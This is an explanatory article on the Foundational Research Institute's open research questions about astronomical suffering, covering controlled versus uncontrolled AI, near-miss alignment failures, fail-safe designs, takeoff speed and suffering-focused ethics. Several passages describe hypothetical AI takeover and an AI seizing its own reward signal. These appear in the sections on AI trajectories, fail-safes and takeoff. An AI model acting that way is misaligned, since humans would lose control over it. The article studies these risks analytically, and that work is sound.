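# The Foundational Research Institute's open research questions on suffering risks

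## What the list was and how it ranked its questions

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. From about 2015 it kept a public page of questions it wanted answered, on topics including artificial intelligence, ethics, wild animals, physics and extraterrestrial life. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, and the page, titled *Open Research Questions*, is still on CLR's site with a notice that it is out of date. FRI introduced the questions as "crucial considerations", meaning facts or arguments that could reverse or greatly change a judgement about what to work on.

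### FRI and its mission

The essayist Brian Tomasik co-founded FRI in July 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll that month to name an organisation for research on future suffering and left a job at Microsoft in October to do research. In an online CV, Tomasik mentions raising FRI's entire 2015 budget and hiring its first full-time employee, so the group behind the list was very small.

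In *Our Mission* (2016), Lukas Gloor described FRI's goal as finding the best ways to reduce risks of astronomical future suffering, or s-risks. He worried that terrible outcomes can happen without evil intent. People have more sympathy for animals than they did in the Middle Ages, yet they harm far more of them, because better farming technology let supply and demand take over. Something similar could happen with space travel and superhuman AI. FRI prioritized preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, though its staff also valued happiness and the fulfilment of people's life goals.

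David Althaus and Gloor defined the term s-risk in a September 2016 essay. The original definition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* catalogue still quotes, covers "events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. A 2019 edit of the essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), instead refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, measured against the future suffering that people can still influence. Under both definitions, an s-risk differs from an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In Althaus and Gloor's example, an event adds $10^{25}$ unhappy beings to a future with $10^{35}$ happy ones, which creates vast suffering but leaves humanity's potential almost intact. FRI's list of questions does not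 use the term s-risk and refers instead to "astronomical amounts of suffering".

### Why questions came before interventions

*Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk report that grew out of an internal document from 2015, gives FRI's reasons for holding back from picking a project and raising money for it. The long-term effects of an action are so hard to trace that FRI often could not tell whether an intervention would reduce suffering or increase it. Its researchers had also kept discovering crucial considerations at a rate that suggested more remained to be found. Money committed early might therefore go to the wrong project, or even a harmful one.

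The report sorts the candidates into short-term work and four ways of affecting the far future through AI: changing whether advanced AI arrives, whether humans control it, how much suffering follows if they do, and how much follows if they don't. Which of these looked best depended on answers FRI did not have. For example, spreading concern for suffering takes time and works through human decisions, so it would achieve almost nothing if AI arrived soon and escaped human control. More humane fish slaughter would become attractive if civilisation seemed likely to end soon. FRI ruled out trying to make AI takeoff less likely, or uncontrolled AI more likely, even if its own research favoured doing so, because many other people care strongly about a good future that depends on well-aligned AI.

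FRI intended to stop doing research eventually. In the report, the "path to impact" is the intervention that would one day look more valuable than further research, and until then FRI planned to gather allies, money and reputation. On the mission page, Gloor made a firmer promise that FRI would "terminate research" once it robustly concluded that more investigation was unlikely to change its view of the best course. It would then spend what remained on carrying out its recommendations. That point has not come, and CLR's catalogue lists 139 outputs, the latest from 2026.

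### Format and date

Each of the top headings on the list has a priority score out of 10, and most also have an expected output, either novel research or contributions to Wikipedia. FRI included Wikipedia because it thought some topics needed only a review and summary of existing literature, which suited an encyclopedia article. FRI meant outsiders to do much of this work. On its *Volunteer* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk encouraged readers to choose a topic, publish on their own site or in a journal, and let the group know. Staff offered advice and, time permitting, comments on drafts. They cautioned that Wikipedia articles on technical AI topics might speed up the risks along with the safety work.

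CLR's catalogue dates the list and most of its subpages on ethics to 2015, but FRI kept editing it. One subpage, a sample bibliography of views that give suffering priority, is from 2016. The notice at the top links to a research agenda from January 2020 and to CLR's priority areas, first published that August. FRI's old web address now leads to the home page of the Center on Long-Term Risk. CLR's site has only the last version of the list, so the headings and scores below are from about 2020, and the 2015 ranking may have been different.

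### The four scored headings

| Heading | Priority | Expected output | A question under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering from controlled vs. uncontrolled artificial intelligence | 10/10 | Mostly novel research | Which AI trajectories would cause significantly more suffering than others? |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 8/10 | None given | What fraction of people hold suffering-focused views? |
| AI takeoff scenarios | 6/10 | Wikipedia contributions and novel research | Who will control development of the first general AI? |
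| Anthropic reasoning and mediocrity | 4/10 | Wikipedia contributions and novel research | Is the far future much less likely to happen than it seems? |

Controlled AI is advanced AI that humans steer, and uncontrolled AI follows its own goals. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or special weight to preventing suffering. Takeoff is the transition from early advanced AI to AI far more capable than humans.

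FRI did not explain on the page how it arrived at the scores, and they are hard to read as a ranking of tasks. Improving a Wikipedia article on one theory of preferences, listed under ethics, gets 8/10, while the whole subject of AI takeoff, including who will build the first general AI, gets 6/10. The scores make more sense as judgements about subjects, applied to each task listed under them. But FRI sometimes graded more finely, as in a subpage, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *More research questions on suffering-focused ethics*, which lists further ethical questions at 7/10 and below.

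### The unscored topics

Nine more headings follow without scores: international cooperation, suffering in physics, moral psychology, wild-animal suffering, future evolution, trajectory changes, extraterrestrial life, epistemology and strategy. FRI then invites readers to choose a topic it has not thought of.

FRI could be working on a topic even if the list gave it no score. The Foundational Research Institute's *Wild animal suffering research plans 2016* (2016) announced a large increase in research on wild animals from June of that year, while partner organisations campaigned on the issue and raised money. On the list, FRI asked how climate change, insecticide use, meat production, poverty reduction and other factors affect wild-animal suffering on net. It also asked whether vegetarianism and veganism build more support for preserving wildlife than concern for the animals' suffering. Support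 for preserving wildlife could be harmful in the view of anyone who thinks that life in the wild contains a great deal of misery.

"Future evolution" is about whether anyone will be in charge. FRI asked how far Darwinian competition, rather than deliberate design, would determine the future, and how likely a "singleton" was, meaning a single power, such as a world government, that makes the important decisions. It also asked whether a singleton formed on Earth could hold together once its agents had spread to galaxies so far apart that messages between them take extremely long to arrive. If it couldn't, rivalry and conflict might return even if things had gone well on Earth.

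Under "trajectory changes," FRI asked which features of the future people can still alter and which will turn out much the same whatever anyone does. Several of the questions come from slides by the researcher Nick Beckstead. One is how often big successes in the past came from people working on a specific challenge of the distant future, and how often from people improving humanity's general ability to cope. FRI was also interested in ways to change values without persuasion. For example, meat grown from cells might weaken prejudice against animals more than leafleting does, since people who no longer eat slaughtered animals have less need to justify the practice.

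The extraterrestrial questions bear directly on whether human expansion into space would be good or bad. FRI asked how likely it was that another civilisation would colonise the region within humanity's reach if humans did not. If another civilisation would, human colonisation mostly changes who runs the region, so its value depends on whether humans are kinder than the average spacefaring species. FRI gave arguments on both sides. Most animals other than mammals and birds seem to show little pure altruism, which suggests that humans are above average. But human males can father very many children and so have an incentive to fight for dominance, and a species that reproduced differently might be more peaceful.

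The list had two questions under epistemology, including whether some other way of looking at reality would imply radically different conclusions about what to do. Under strategy, FRI asked which of all these questions it could "hand off" to future generations and which needed answers now.

This version of the list has no heading for AI bargaining or for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, although people often associate both with the group. FRI's best-known work in those areas came later. Caspar Oesterheld's paper on cooperation across the multiverse appeared in August 2017, and Tobias Baumann's proposal for deflecting threats appeared in February 2018.

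### Anthropic reasoning and the simulation argument

The lowest-scored heading deserves a longer explanation, because an answer to it could have overturned FRI's whole focus on the far future.

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the universe from the fact that the reasoner exists, at a particular time and in particular circumstances. The doomsday argument, a famous and disputed example, treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If civilisation lasts vastly longer than it has so far, nearly all humans will be born after today, and a random draw would almost certainly pick one of them. An early birth is therefore evidence that the total will be small. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 100 billion people have been born so far and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance that a random human is among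 the first 100 billion is one in two in the first case and one in 2,000 in the second. Someone who initially thought the two totals equally likely should now favour the smaller by 1,000 to 1.

Many thinkers reject this, for different reasons. Some narrow the reference class, the set of observers from which the draw comes. If the class includes only people who live before space colonisation, being one of them is unsurprising. Others give a higher starting probability to worlds with more observers. In the example, the larger total then starts out 1,000 times more likely, and the two factors cancel. A few would drop the idea of discrete observers within a reference class altogether. FRI regarded the matter as unsolved.

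A related puzzle about influence troubled FRI. The principle of mediocrity holds that observers should expect to be typical. People alive now seem very untypical, because their generation may be among those that create the AI systems that colonise this part of the universe. If the future will hold astronomically many minds, hardly any of them can be in such a position, so it is suspicious to find oneself there. FRI asked whether people should therefore think the far future much less likely than it appears. It hoped for more clues from the Fermi paradox (the absence of any visible alien civilisation) and the Great Filter, the idea that some step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation is extremely hard to pass.

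Alternatively, the position may be less special than it looks. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas sets out this idea, which goes back to Nick Bostrom. A future civilisation could run millions of simulations of the twenty-first century, in which everything would look to the simulated people as it does to us. If simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones, we are most likely simulated. The argument is only as strong as the belief that the simulations are so numerous.

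In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) used this to question the view that the far future matters incomparably more than the present. Most simulations are probably short, since the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. A short simulation ends before its far future arrives, so attempts to shape the far future achieve something only in the unsimulated world. Helping beings alive today achieves something in short simulations as well. A person who decides to help is in effect deciding for every exact copy of themselves, so the help is repeated in each simulation detailed enough to include the beings it benefits.

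Tomasik put this into a formula for the ratio of the value of far-future action, $L$, to the value of short-term action, $S$:

$$\frac{L}{S} \approx \frac{T \cdot D}{E/N + F}$$

$E$ is the amount of sentient experience on Earth in the next century or two, and $N$ is the amount that an average civilisation creates once it can colonise space, so $E/N$ is tiny, perhaps $10^{-30}$ or less. $F$ is the share of that later experience made up of detailed simulations of planets that are about to colonise space, as Earth seems to be. $T$ adjusts for future experience being more intense and easier to shape, and $D$ is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably. Tomasik derived the same ratio both by treating a person as a random draw from everyone who seems to live on Earth before colonisation and by counting the effects of all of a person's copies together.

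Tomasik's guesses were as follows.

- $T = 10^4$, in case 0.01% of future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ordinary experience on Earth.
- $D = 10^{-3}$, made up of a factor of a tenth for doubt about whether a far-future project helps or harms and a factor of a hundredth for the chance that later generations, or AI, undo it.
- $F = 10^{-6}$, on the assumption that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into simulating ancestors and that 1% of those simulations cover the present period.

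The far future comes out ahead by a factor of about $10^7$. Without any simulations, the same guesses would put it ahead by a factor of $10^{31}$. The simulation argument therefore lowers the ratio by 24 orders of magnitude without changing the order of priority. It also caps the ratio, so once $F$ is well above $10^{-30}$, assuming a still larger future no longer makes far-future work look any better.

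This matters even to people who doubt that they live in a simulation. On Tomasik's account a probability of 1%, or even 0.01%, is enough, because the worlds with many simulations are also the ones in which short-term help does the most good. The weak point is $F$, for which there is almost no evidence. If it were $10^{-20}$, the far future's lead would go back up to $10^{21}$. Even a large $F$ would not be enough by itself to favour short-term help, because $F$ is a share and cannot exceed 1, so with Tomasik's values for $T$ and $D$ the ratio never falls below about 10. But if most simulations serve science and contain no unusually intense experience, $T$ is close to 1, and an $F$ above one in a thousand would favour the short term. In its report on paths to impact, FRI listed a belief that most of our copies live in short-lived simulations as one of the conditions under which it would turn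 to short-term projects, such as work on wild-animal suffering.

### How later directories listed the page

Other people who collected research questions for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their time and money, passed the list on. Stafforini (2017), in *The most important questions and problems*, called it a "comprehensive ranking of open research questions, rated by importance", though the page scored only four of its thirteen headings. Gertler (2019), in *What are some lists of open questions in effective altruism?*, could think of only four such resources, including FRI's. By April 2020 there were dozens. The researcher Michael Aird (MichaelA, 2020), in *A central directory for open research questions*, lists the page among the collections on the long-term future and existential risk and marks it "no date".

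It is doubtful that any of this brought FRI the outside help it wanted. The comments under Aird's directory are discouraging, though they concern other lists. Edo Arad, who had published a collection of projects, wrote that nobody had contacted him about taking one on. He thought people found it hard to motivate themselves to work alone on someone else's problems. At the end of 2021, MichaelA could not name anyone who had picked a project from the directory and finished it.

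## Would human-controlled or uncontrolled AI cause more suffering?

FRI gave its top score to comparing controlled and uncontrolled AI. Humans might lose control because programmers overlooked something or because machines outcompeted people economically. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the list, FRI noted that other groups had studied what advanced AI would mean for human flourishing, but few had asked which kind of AI would cause more suffering.

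The answer isn't obvious. Most people fear uncontrolled AI because it might kill everyone, but that would also end all human and animal suffering on Earth. Any later suffering would depend on what the AI builds. The main early attempt to answer the question was Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated in 2019). Tomasik preferred "controlled" to "friendly" or "aligned" because those words suggest a good outcome. Controlled AI includes AI controlled by cruel people.

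### What an advanced AI would compute

FRI first asked how an AI would divide its resources between the things it values and instrumental computation, meaning the learning, planning and simulating it does to achieve its goals. If instrumental computation takes up most of the resources, and all advanced AIs need much the same kinds, whether humans control the AI matters less.

The usual toy example of an uncontrolled AI is one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik thought that almost any goal would lead an AI to colonise space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. But once a paperclip factory was running, it could consist mostly of simple machines repeating fixed steps, without the hunger, predation and accidents that make animals suffer. A few intelligent supervisors would remain, plus at least a few planets' worth of computing for science and for planning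 against alien invasion.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggested that an AI with a modest goal might cause more suffering than one with an unlimited goal. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible has fewer resources for making them whenever it spends some on research, whereas one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip gives up almost nothing. It can therefore devote nearly everything it controls to research, defence and checking that the paperclip is safe. Gloor noted a possible exception, because an AI that is easy to satisfy is also easier to bargain with.

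### Could the workers and simulations suffer?

FRI asked whether uncontrolled AI would do its engineering with animal-like robots or with tiny, simple machines, and whether the simple machines would suffer less. Tomasik found it plausible that robots would feel something like stress or fear if they navigated and avoided danger in roughly the same way as animals. A designer could switch off a robot's fear of injury, but the robot might still be distressed by failing at its task.

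In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) suggested that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution arrived at it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, might build workers that feel pain if they worked best that way. It might also lack empathy, which humans evolved for reasons that may not apply to an AI with no equals.

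The workers might also lack pleasures to make up for their suffering. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would have little use for workers who build up resources of their own. Sotala and Gloor treated this as possible if the theory is right. All of these arguments also depend on which systems can be conscious.

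An AI might also run simulations with minds inside them, for example to study human psychology or to estimate how common aliens are. Simulating evolution could recreate the suffering of wild animals many times over. FRI asked how much computing power such simulations would need, and Tomasik gave a rough limit. When he wrote, simulating the folding of one protein took a supercomputer with vastly more atoms than the protein, and the simulation ran far more slowly than real folding. A perfect simulation of a planet would probably need a computer at least as large as the planet. If so, an AI with billions of planets could fully simulate at most billions of worlds.

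Coarser simulations would need much less computing power, and ecologists already use them. But they only partly reduce the concern about suffering, because a sensible AI would simulate rocks and oceans coarsely and keep the detail for whatever mattered most to its question, which would often be the living things.

### What only humans would want to run

Human control should reduce some of this suffering, since many people would object to cruel experiments and to workers in pain. But humans also want things that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create. They might fill virtual worlds with conscious characters for entertainment, or recreate nature, including predators. Some would hurt others for pleasure. In one of Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of these rulers are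 psychopaths.

Tomasik put invented numbers on both sides, in arbitrary units, with suffering as negative. The totals below are the sums of his figures.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other internal parts | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | none given |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | none given | −0.2 |
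| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none given | −3 |
| Simulations that humans value for themselves | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik estimated that human-inspired AI would cause slightly more suffering. Its figure for worker programs is higher because human values are complicated and often need continual computation, while a paperclip needs none once it is made. The largest difference comes from simulations that people value for their own sake. Tomasik didn't think most of these would be terrible, but he thought there might be so many that a small share of horrific ones would add up.

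The ranking is very sensitive to individual guesses. Halving that one guess, from −100 to −50, would put human-inspired AI ahead, and so would a small change in the most speculative row, about whether an AI could enlarge the universe or create new ones. Tomasik attached "huge error bars" to the whole exercise. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that a first guess may favour human-inspired AI, and that controlled AI seemed more likely good than bad, which doesn't fit his figures. It is safest to read the numbers as a list of things to consider, since they give no real evidence about which future is worse.

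The comparison also leaves out a future that nobody controls. Sotala and Gloor argued that competition could produce vast suffering even without a superintelligence. For example, if anxious copies of human minds worked harder than happy ones, employers who used anxious copies would outcompete the rest. A superintelligence with good values could stop this, which is why their paper's title calls superintelligence a possible cure as well as a cause. They also reported a more hopeful argument, that people are mostly lazy rather than evil and will drop cruel practices such as factory farming once more efficient alternatives exist.

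Their main claim was that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. To support the claim about probability, they described several plausible routes to such outcomes but didn't estimate how likely any of them was. This justifies more research but doesn't show that the two probabilities are close.

### Finer categories and near misses

FRI suspected that two categories were too few. It suggested splitting controlled AI by who decides: voters, an authoritarian government or the market. Uncontrolled AI could be a maximiser (which tries to create as much of something as possible), a minimiser (which tries to get rid of something) or a society of many AIs.

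These distinctions can matter more than the original one. Tomasik guessed that a minimiser would aim to shrink the universe, and changed its figure in that row from −100 to +50. That change alone improves the total for uncontrolled AI from −210 to −60. A controlled AI can also be reckless. In an example from Sotala and Gloor, an AI faithfully pursues the greatest total happiness and accepts an estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. It might use suffering workers only because designing better ones would take too long.

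The most important addition was a category between human-controlled and uncontrolled AI, the near miss, in which developers get an AI close to human values but make some mistake. The result may be worse than complete failure. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create people, but an AI that nearly shares human values might create enormous numbers of them and get their living conditions wrong.

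Tomasik gave two examples in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error flips a plus sign to a minus, and it pursues the worst possible world. This is a toy case, and engineers could guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. Still, people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. This nearly correct reply did more harm than gibberish would have.

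In the second example, humans ask an AI to fill space with happy minds, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer much less than in the first example, because the AI isn't aiming for suffering, but there could be astronomically many minds.

Near misses could change the value of safety work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that uncontrolled AI causes 100 units of suffering, controlled AI causes 40 and a near miss causes 1,000. If near misses are impossible and the other two outcomes are equally likely, the expected suffering is 70 units. Now suppose that safety work cuts the chance of uncontrolled AI from 50% to 40%.

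| Where the 10 percentage points go | Calculation | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| All to controlled AI | 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 40 | 64 |
| Half a point to near misses, the rest to controlled AI | 0.40 × 100 + 0.595 × 40 + 0.005 × 1,000 | 68.8 |
| One point to near misses, the rest to controlled AI | 0.40 × 100 + 0.59 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,000 | 73.6 |

The work breaks even if 0.625 points go to near misses. Below that it reduces expected suffering, and above that it increases it, even though it has made human control more likely. More generally, if $U$, $C$ and $N$ are the suffering from uncontrolled AI, controlled AI and a near miss, the break-even share of the probability moved is

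$$\frac{U-C}{N-C}$$

which here is 60/960, or one sixteenth. The share doesn't depend on how much probability the work moves. If a near miss caused 10,000 units instead, the share would fall to about 0.6%. And if controlled AI were no better than uncontrolled AI to begin with, as Tomasik's totals suggest, safety work would increase suffering without any near misses at all.

The example assumes that more safety work always adds to the risk of near misses. In the essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik expected the risk to rise and then fall. It is close to zero with no work on human values and zero with perfect work, so it peaks somewhere in between. Whether an extra year of research helps depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and nobody knows which side that is. Tomasik also doubted that near misses are worse overall. An AI with roughly human values might avoid the worst kinds of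 agony, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to leave them out of its simulations.

### The case for fail-safe measures

FRI responded by dropping the question of whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad. Gloor admitted that the group had focused too much on that general question, which "may be less important" than finding the parts of AI safety that most reduce suffering. This was a striking change for the list's top-ranked topic, though the list also included the question of whether AI could "fail safe". In the report's original, bolder subtitle, Gloor suggested that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention".

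A fail-safe measure is a design meant to prevent an AI that fails to do what humans want from causing vast suffering. Gloor argued that this should be easier than ensuring a reliably good future, which requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, work out which values to give it, program them in and protect the AI from many unexpected failures. Few people were working on such measures, and Gloor thought that almost every moral view could support them.

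He proposed three kinds of work:

- Solve the problems that lead to the worst near misses first, so that later progress on AI safety is less likely to end in one.
- Apply safety research to the types of AI that would do the most harm if control failed. Gloor's main example was AI that learns from rewards. It might seize control of its own reward signal, and would then resemble the paperclip protector, with almost unlimited resources left over for instrumental computation.
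- Make failure less harmful. An AI could have a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. Researchers could also test early systems on harmless "dummy" goals, in case one of them became superintelligent unexpectedly.

Sotala and Gloor added an idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to never give an AI a complete description of human values. Flipping a sign would then not point the AI towards the worst possible world, because the AI wouldn't have the information to find it.

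In the invented example, suppose one percentage point still goes to near misses, but a fail-safe measure halves their harm from 1,000 units to 500. Expected suffering falls from 73.6 to 68.6, which is below the original 70. The best argument for Gloor's approach is that the measure helps whether controlled or uncontrolled AI is worse, so people can act before they have answered FRI's hardest question.

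It is unclear whether anyone can specify such a measure. Tomasik suggested stopping an uncontrolled AI from colonising space, but pointed out that anyone able to do this could probably control the AI altogether. Backup goals have similar problems, because somebody has to choose the checks, get people with different values to agree on them and make sure the backup takes over at the right moment. Sotala and Gloor warned that even "reduce suffering" could be a dangerous backup goal, since another AI could threaten to create suffering to get its way.

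It is also unclear which goals are safest. The argument from opportunity costs favours an AI that wants endless paperclips over one that protects a single paperclip. But Tomasik observed that the first AI, unlike the second, might try to create new universes to hold more paperclips. If researchers can't rank two toy goals, they are far from having a design to recommend to a company. Tomasik was also less sure than Gloor that others would agree. He guessed that if an AI were going to kill everyone, most AI scientists would at least want it to spread life and complexity through space.

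Fail-safe measures may also be easiest to introduce in the projects that need them least. Gloor expected researchers who already worried about safety to be open to such measures, but a careless project might build an uncontrolled AI without any.

Another objection is that ordinary alignment work, which tries to make AI act on human values, may serve people concerned about suffering just as well. Most humans don't want vast suffering, so an AI that shared their values should prevent it. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor put general alignment work first among their recommendations. Tomasik gave it only 4/10 in a ranking of projects, partly because he expected many others to fund it. He gave suffering-focused safety 10/10.

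The weak point in the case for ordinary alignment is the values that AI would be aligned with. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that AI faithful to society's present values could preserve and amplify its moral blind spots, or even lock them in. Factory farming shows that this could happen. Ordinary alignment probably protects against AI that is indifferent to everyone, but it does much less to protect beings that most humans ignore. A more recent proposal, *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, takes a middle course by examining which mainstream policies would also reduce suffering and how to modify the others.

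### How fast, and in whose hands?

The takeoff questions, rated 6/10, matter here because the speed of takeoff determines who could put any of this into practice. In a hard takeoff, one AI or a small team of developers rapidly gains enough power to take over the world, so the outcome depends on a few people. In a soft takeoff, AI spreads through the economy slowly enough for laws, markets and public attitudes to shape it.

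Tomasik leaned towards expecting a soft takeoff, because almost all progress in AI had come in small steps, and an AI trying to take over the world by improving itself would have to outpace the whole world economy. It would do better to specialise and trade, as people do. But he didn't think a soft takeoff would keep humans in control. Machines could become useful trading partners, then put people out of business, and gain political power along the way.

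Others at FRI took a fast transition more seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues in one section that the move from human to superhuman intelligence could be rapid. In a 2017 paper summarised on the Center's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* page, Kaj Sotala used research on human expertise and intelligence to examine how much more powerful than humans an AI could become and how easily it could get there.

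Sotala also questioned whether speed was the right focus. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* reports that he described ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage without improving itself, or through a soft or collective takeoff. If he was right, a slow transition does not guarantee safety. Baumann (2017) argued in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* that whether to write technical papers or spread better values depends on how one expects AI to develop.

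FRI asked whether the US military, the Chinese military, Google, wealthy investors or private individuals would control the first general AI. The answer is still only partial, but as of late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Tomasik had thought academia or government might be better suited to the work, though he allowed that Google might lead. His median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away. That now looks much too long, since AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

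Believers in a hard takeoff expected that feedback. But several companies have stayed close together, and AI has spread through the economy as it improved, which is more like a soft takeoff. The question is still open because the feedback could get stronger.

FRI also asked whether open-source development would make human control of AI more or less likely. It suggested that openness might help because outsiders could find faults in the code and safety researchers could study real systems. FRI also saw ways it could hinder control, since careless users could remove safeguards, malicious users could run the AI themselves, progress might speed up, and a larger number of powerful parties would make cooperation harder. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged openness mostly beneficial in the short term but found its long-term effects complex.

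Today the debate is mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though developers may keep the training data and methods private. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* credits open-weight models with enabling innovation and preventing the concentration of power, but calls for strong defences against misuse. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. Open release has therefore given more people access to powerful AI, as FRI predicted in its fourth argument. It is much harder to tell whether this has made human control less likely.

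The Centre for Future Generations has also produced the kind of finer classification of takeoff scenarios that FRI wanted. Its five scenarios, which include a plateau in AI's abilities, growing corporate power, competition between countries and a rapid takeoff by self-improving AI, differ in how fast AI progresses and who holds power. Answering FRI's top question would still require estimating how much suffering each scenario contains.

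## How much does suffering count, and which minds can suffer?

Such an estimate would require more than knowing what each scenario contains. Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is worth having, because only one of them thinks enough happiness can make up for torture. They could also disagree about whether the machines in it feel anything. FRI rated the ethics of suffering 8/10, but the question of which processes count as suffering only 5/10.

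### Satisfied preferences and empty worlds

FRI wanted someone to defend antifrustrationism, an unusual theory by the philosopher Christoph Fehige. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige assumed that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Antifrustrationism holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is as good as no preference at all, while a frustrated preference is bad. On this view, making someone want a glass of water and then giving them one is no better than leaving them alone.

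Suppose that all preferences are equally strong and that each frustrated one counts as −1.

| Option | If each satisfied preference counts as +1 | Under antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| A life with ten satisfied preferences and one frustrated | +9 | −1 |
| No life | 0 | 0 |

Raising the ten satisfied preferences to ten million would change only the middle column. A new life can at best be as good as no life, and only if none of the person's preferences is ever frustrated. Killing is still harmful, because people who are already alive usually want to go on living and death frustrates that preference.

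On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* page, FRI listed eight works that criticise the theory and suggested a journal article in reply. It found the objections of Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting.

The most damaging objection is about extinction. If one frustrated preference makes a life worse than no life, then a planet of ten billion very happy people, each with one small disappointment, is worse than a lifeless one. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, name Holtug among those who have raised this problem for a related view. Many future people will almost certainly have lives dominated by suffering, and if happy lives cannot offset them, extinction looks preferable. Other philosophers dispute the argument.

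Extinction would also frustrate the many people alive today who want humanity to continue, but this doesn't help a defender of antifrustrationism much, because the frustrated preferences of later generations would soon outnumber theirs. A better reply draws on Arrhenius (2017), one of the critics, who wrote that it is surprisingly difficult to find any theory of duties to future generations that meets even minimal conditions. If every theory has some implication that seems unacceptable, one such implication is not enough to refute antifrustrationism. But some implications are worse than others, and a preference for the lifeless rock must be among the hardest to accept. Simon Knutsson, who translated Swedish sources for FRI's bibliography, accepts it anyway and thinks the best possible population size is zero.

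The Asymmetry, which FRI scored 7/10, is a milder view about whole lives. It holds that adding a person with a bad life makes an outcome worse, but adding a person with a good life doesn't make it better. The life in the table is mostly successful, so a supporter of the Asymmetry could be neutral about creating it, while an antifrustrationist must consider it bad. People often call the Asymmetry counterintuitive because very good lives seem to improve the world. FRI asked whether such lives still seem to do so after careful thought, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's page of further ethical questions.

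The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a traveller who can either fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to a planet of 1,000 miserable beings and make them happy. Many people would help the 1,000 first. This only weakly supports the Asymmetry, because someone who thinks it good to create happy beings might still feel a stronger duty to those who already exist.

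### A day of torture for ten happy years

Someone might say they would accept one day of torture in exchange for ten extra happy years. Taken literally, this means that about 3,650 happy days are good enough to make up for a day of torture. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* page, FRI asked what, if anything, follows from such statements.

People who weigh happy years against torture are usually comfortable at the time and might answer differently during the torture. Many have never experienced extreme suffering, so FRI wanted to know what torture victims thought. It also asked whether people judge pain differently in retrospect. These trade-offs assume that happy years can compensate for torture. In some Buddhist theories, years that contain any wish for things to be different can't compensate for anything, because they are worse than a tranquil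 state or not existing. FRI suggested leaving that possibility open and studying the trade-offs anyway.

In August 2016, FRI published the bibliography it had wanted, Max Daniel's *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views*. It gathers works for and against giving suffering priority, to save researchers from searching for them or repeating old work. One of them, by Bengt Brülde, describes the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in 1973 and wanted to die. Doctors treated him against his will in a series of painful procedures, and he eventually returned to a normal life. He was fairly satisfied with that life but did not think it made up for the suffering. Unlike most people who answer such questions, Cowart had experienced both the suffering and the life that followed. Still, another survivor might have reached the opposite conclusion.

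FRI's 2016 case also raises the problem that a choice for oneself may not justify the same choice for others. A person might think it worthwhile to cross painfully hot sand to swim in the sea. But if that person used 10% of a supercomputer to create moments of burning feet and 90% to create moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them, nobody who felt the sand would get the swim. The example shows how much ordinary trade-offs depend on cravings, plans and the unity of a life. It can't rule out all trade-offs between individuals, however, because governments make them whenever they build a road on which some people will die.

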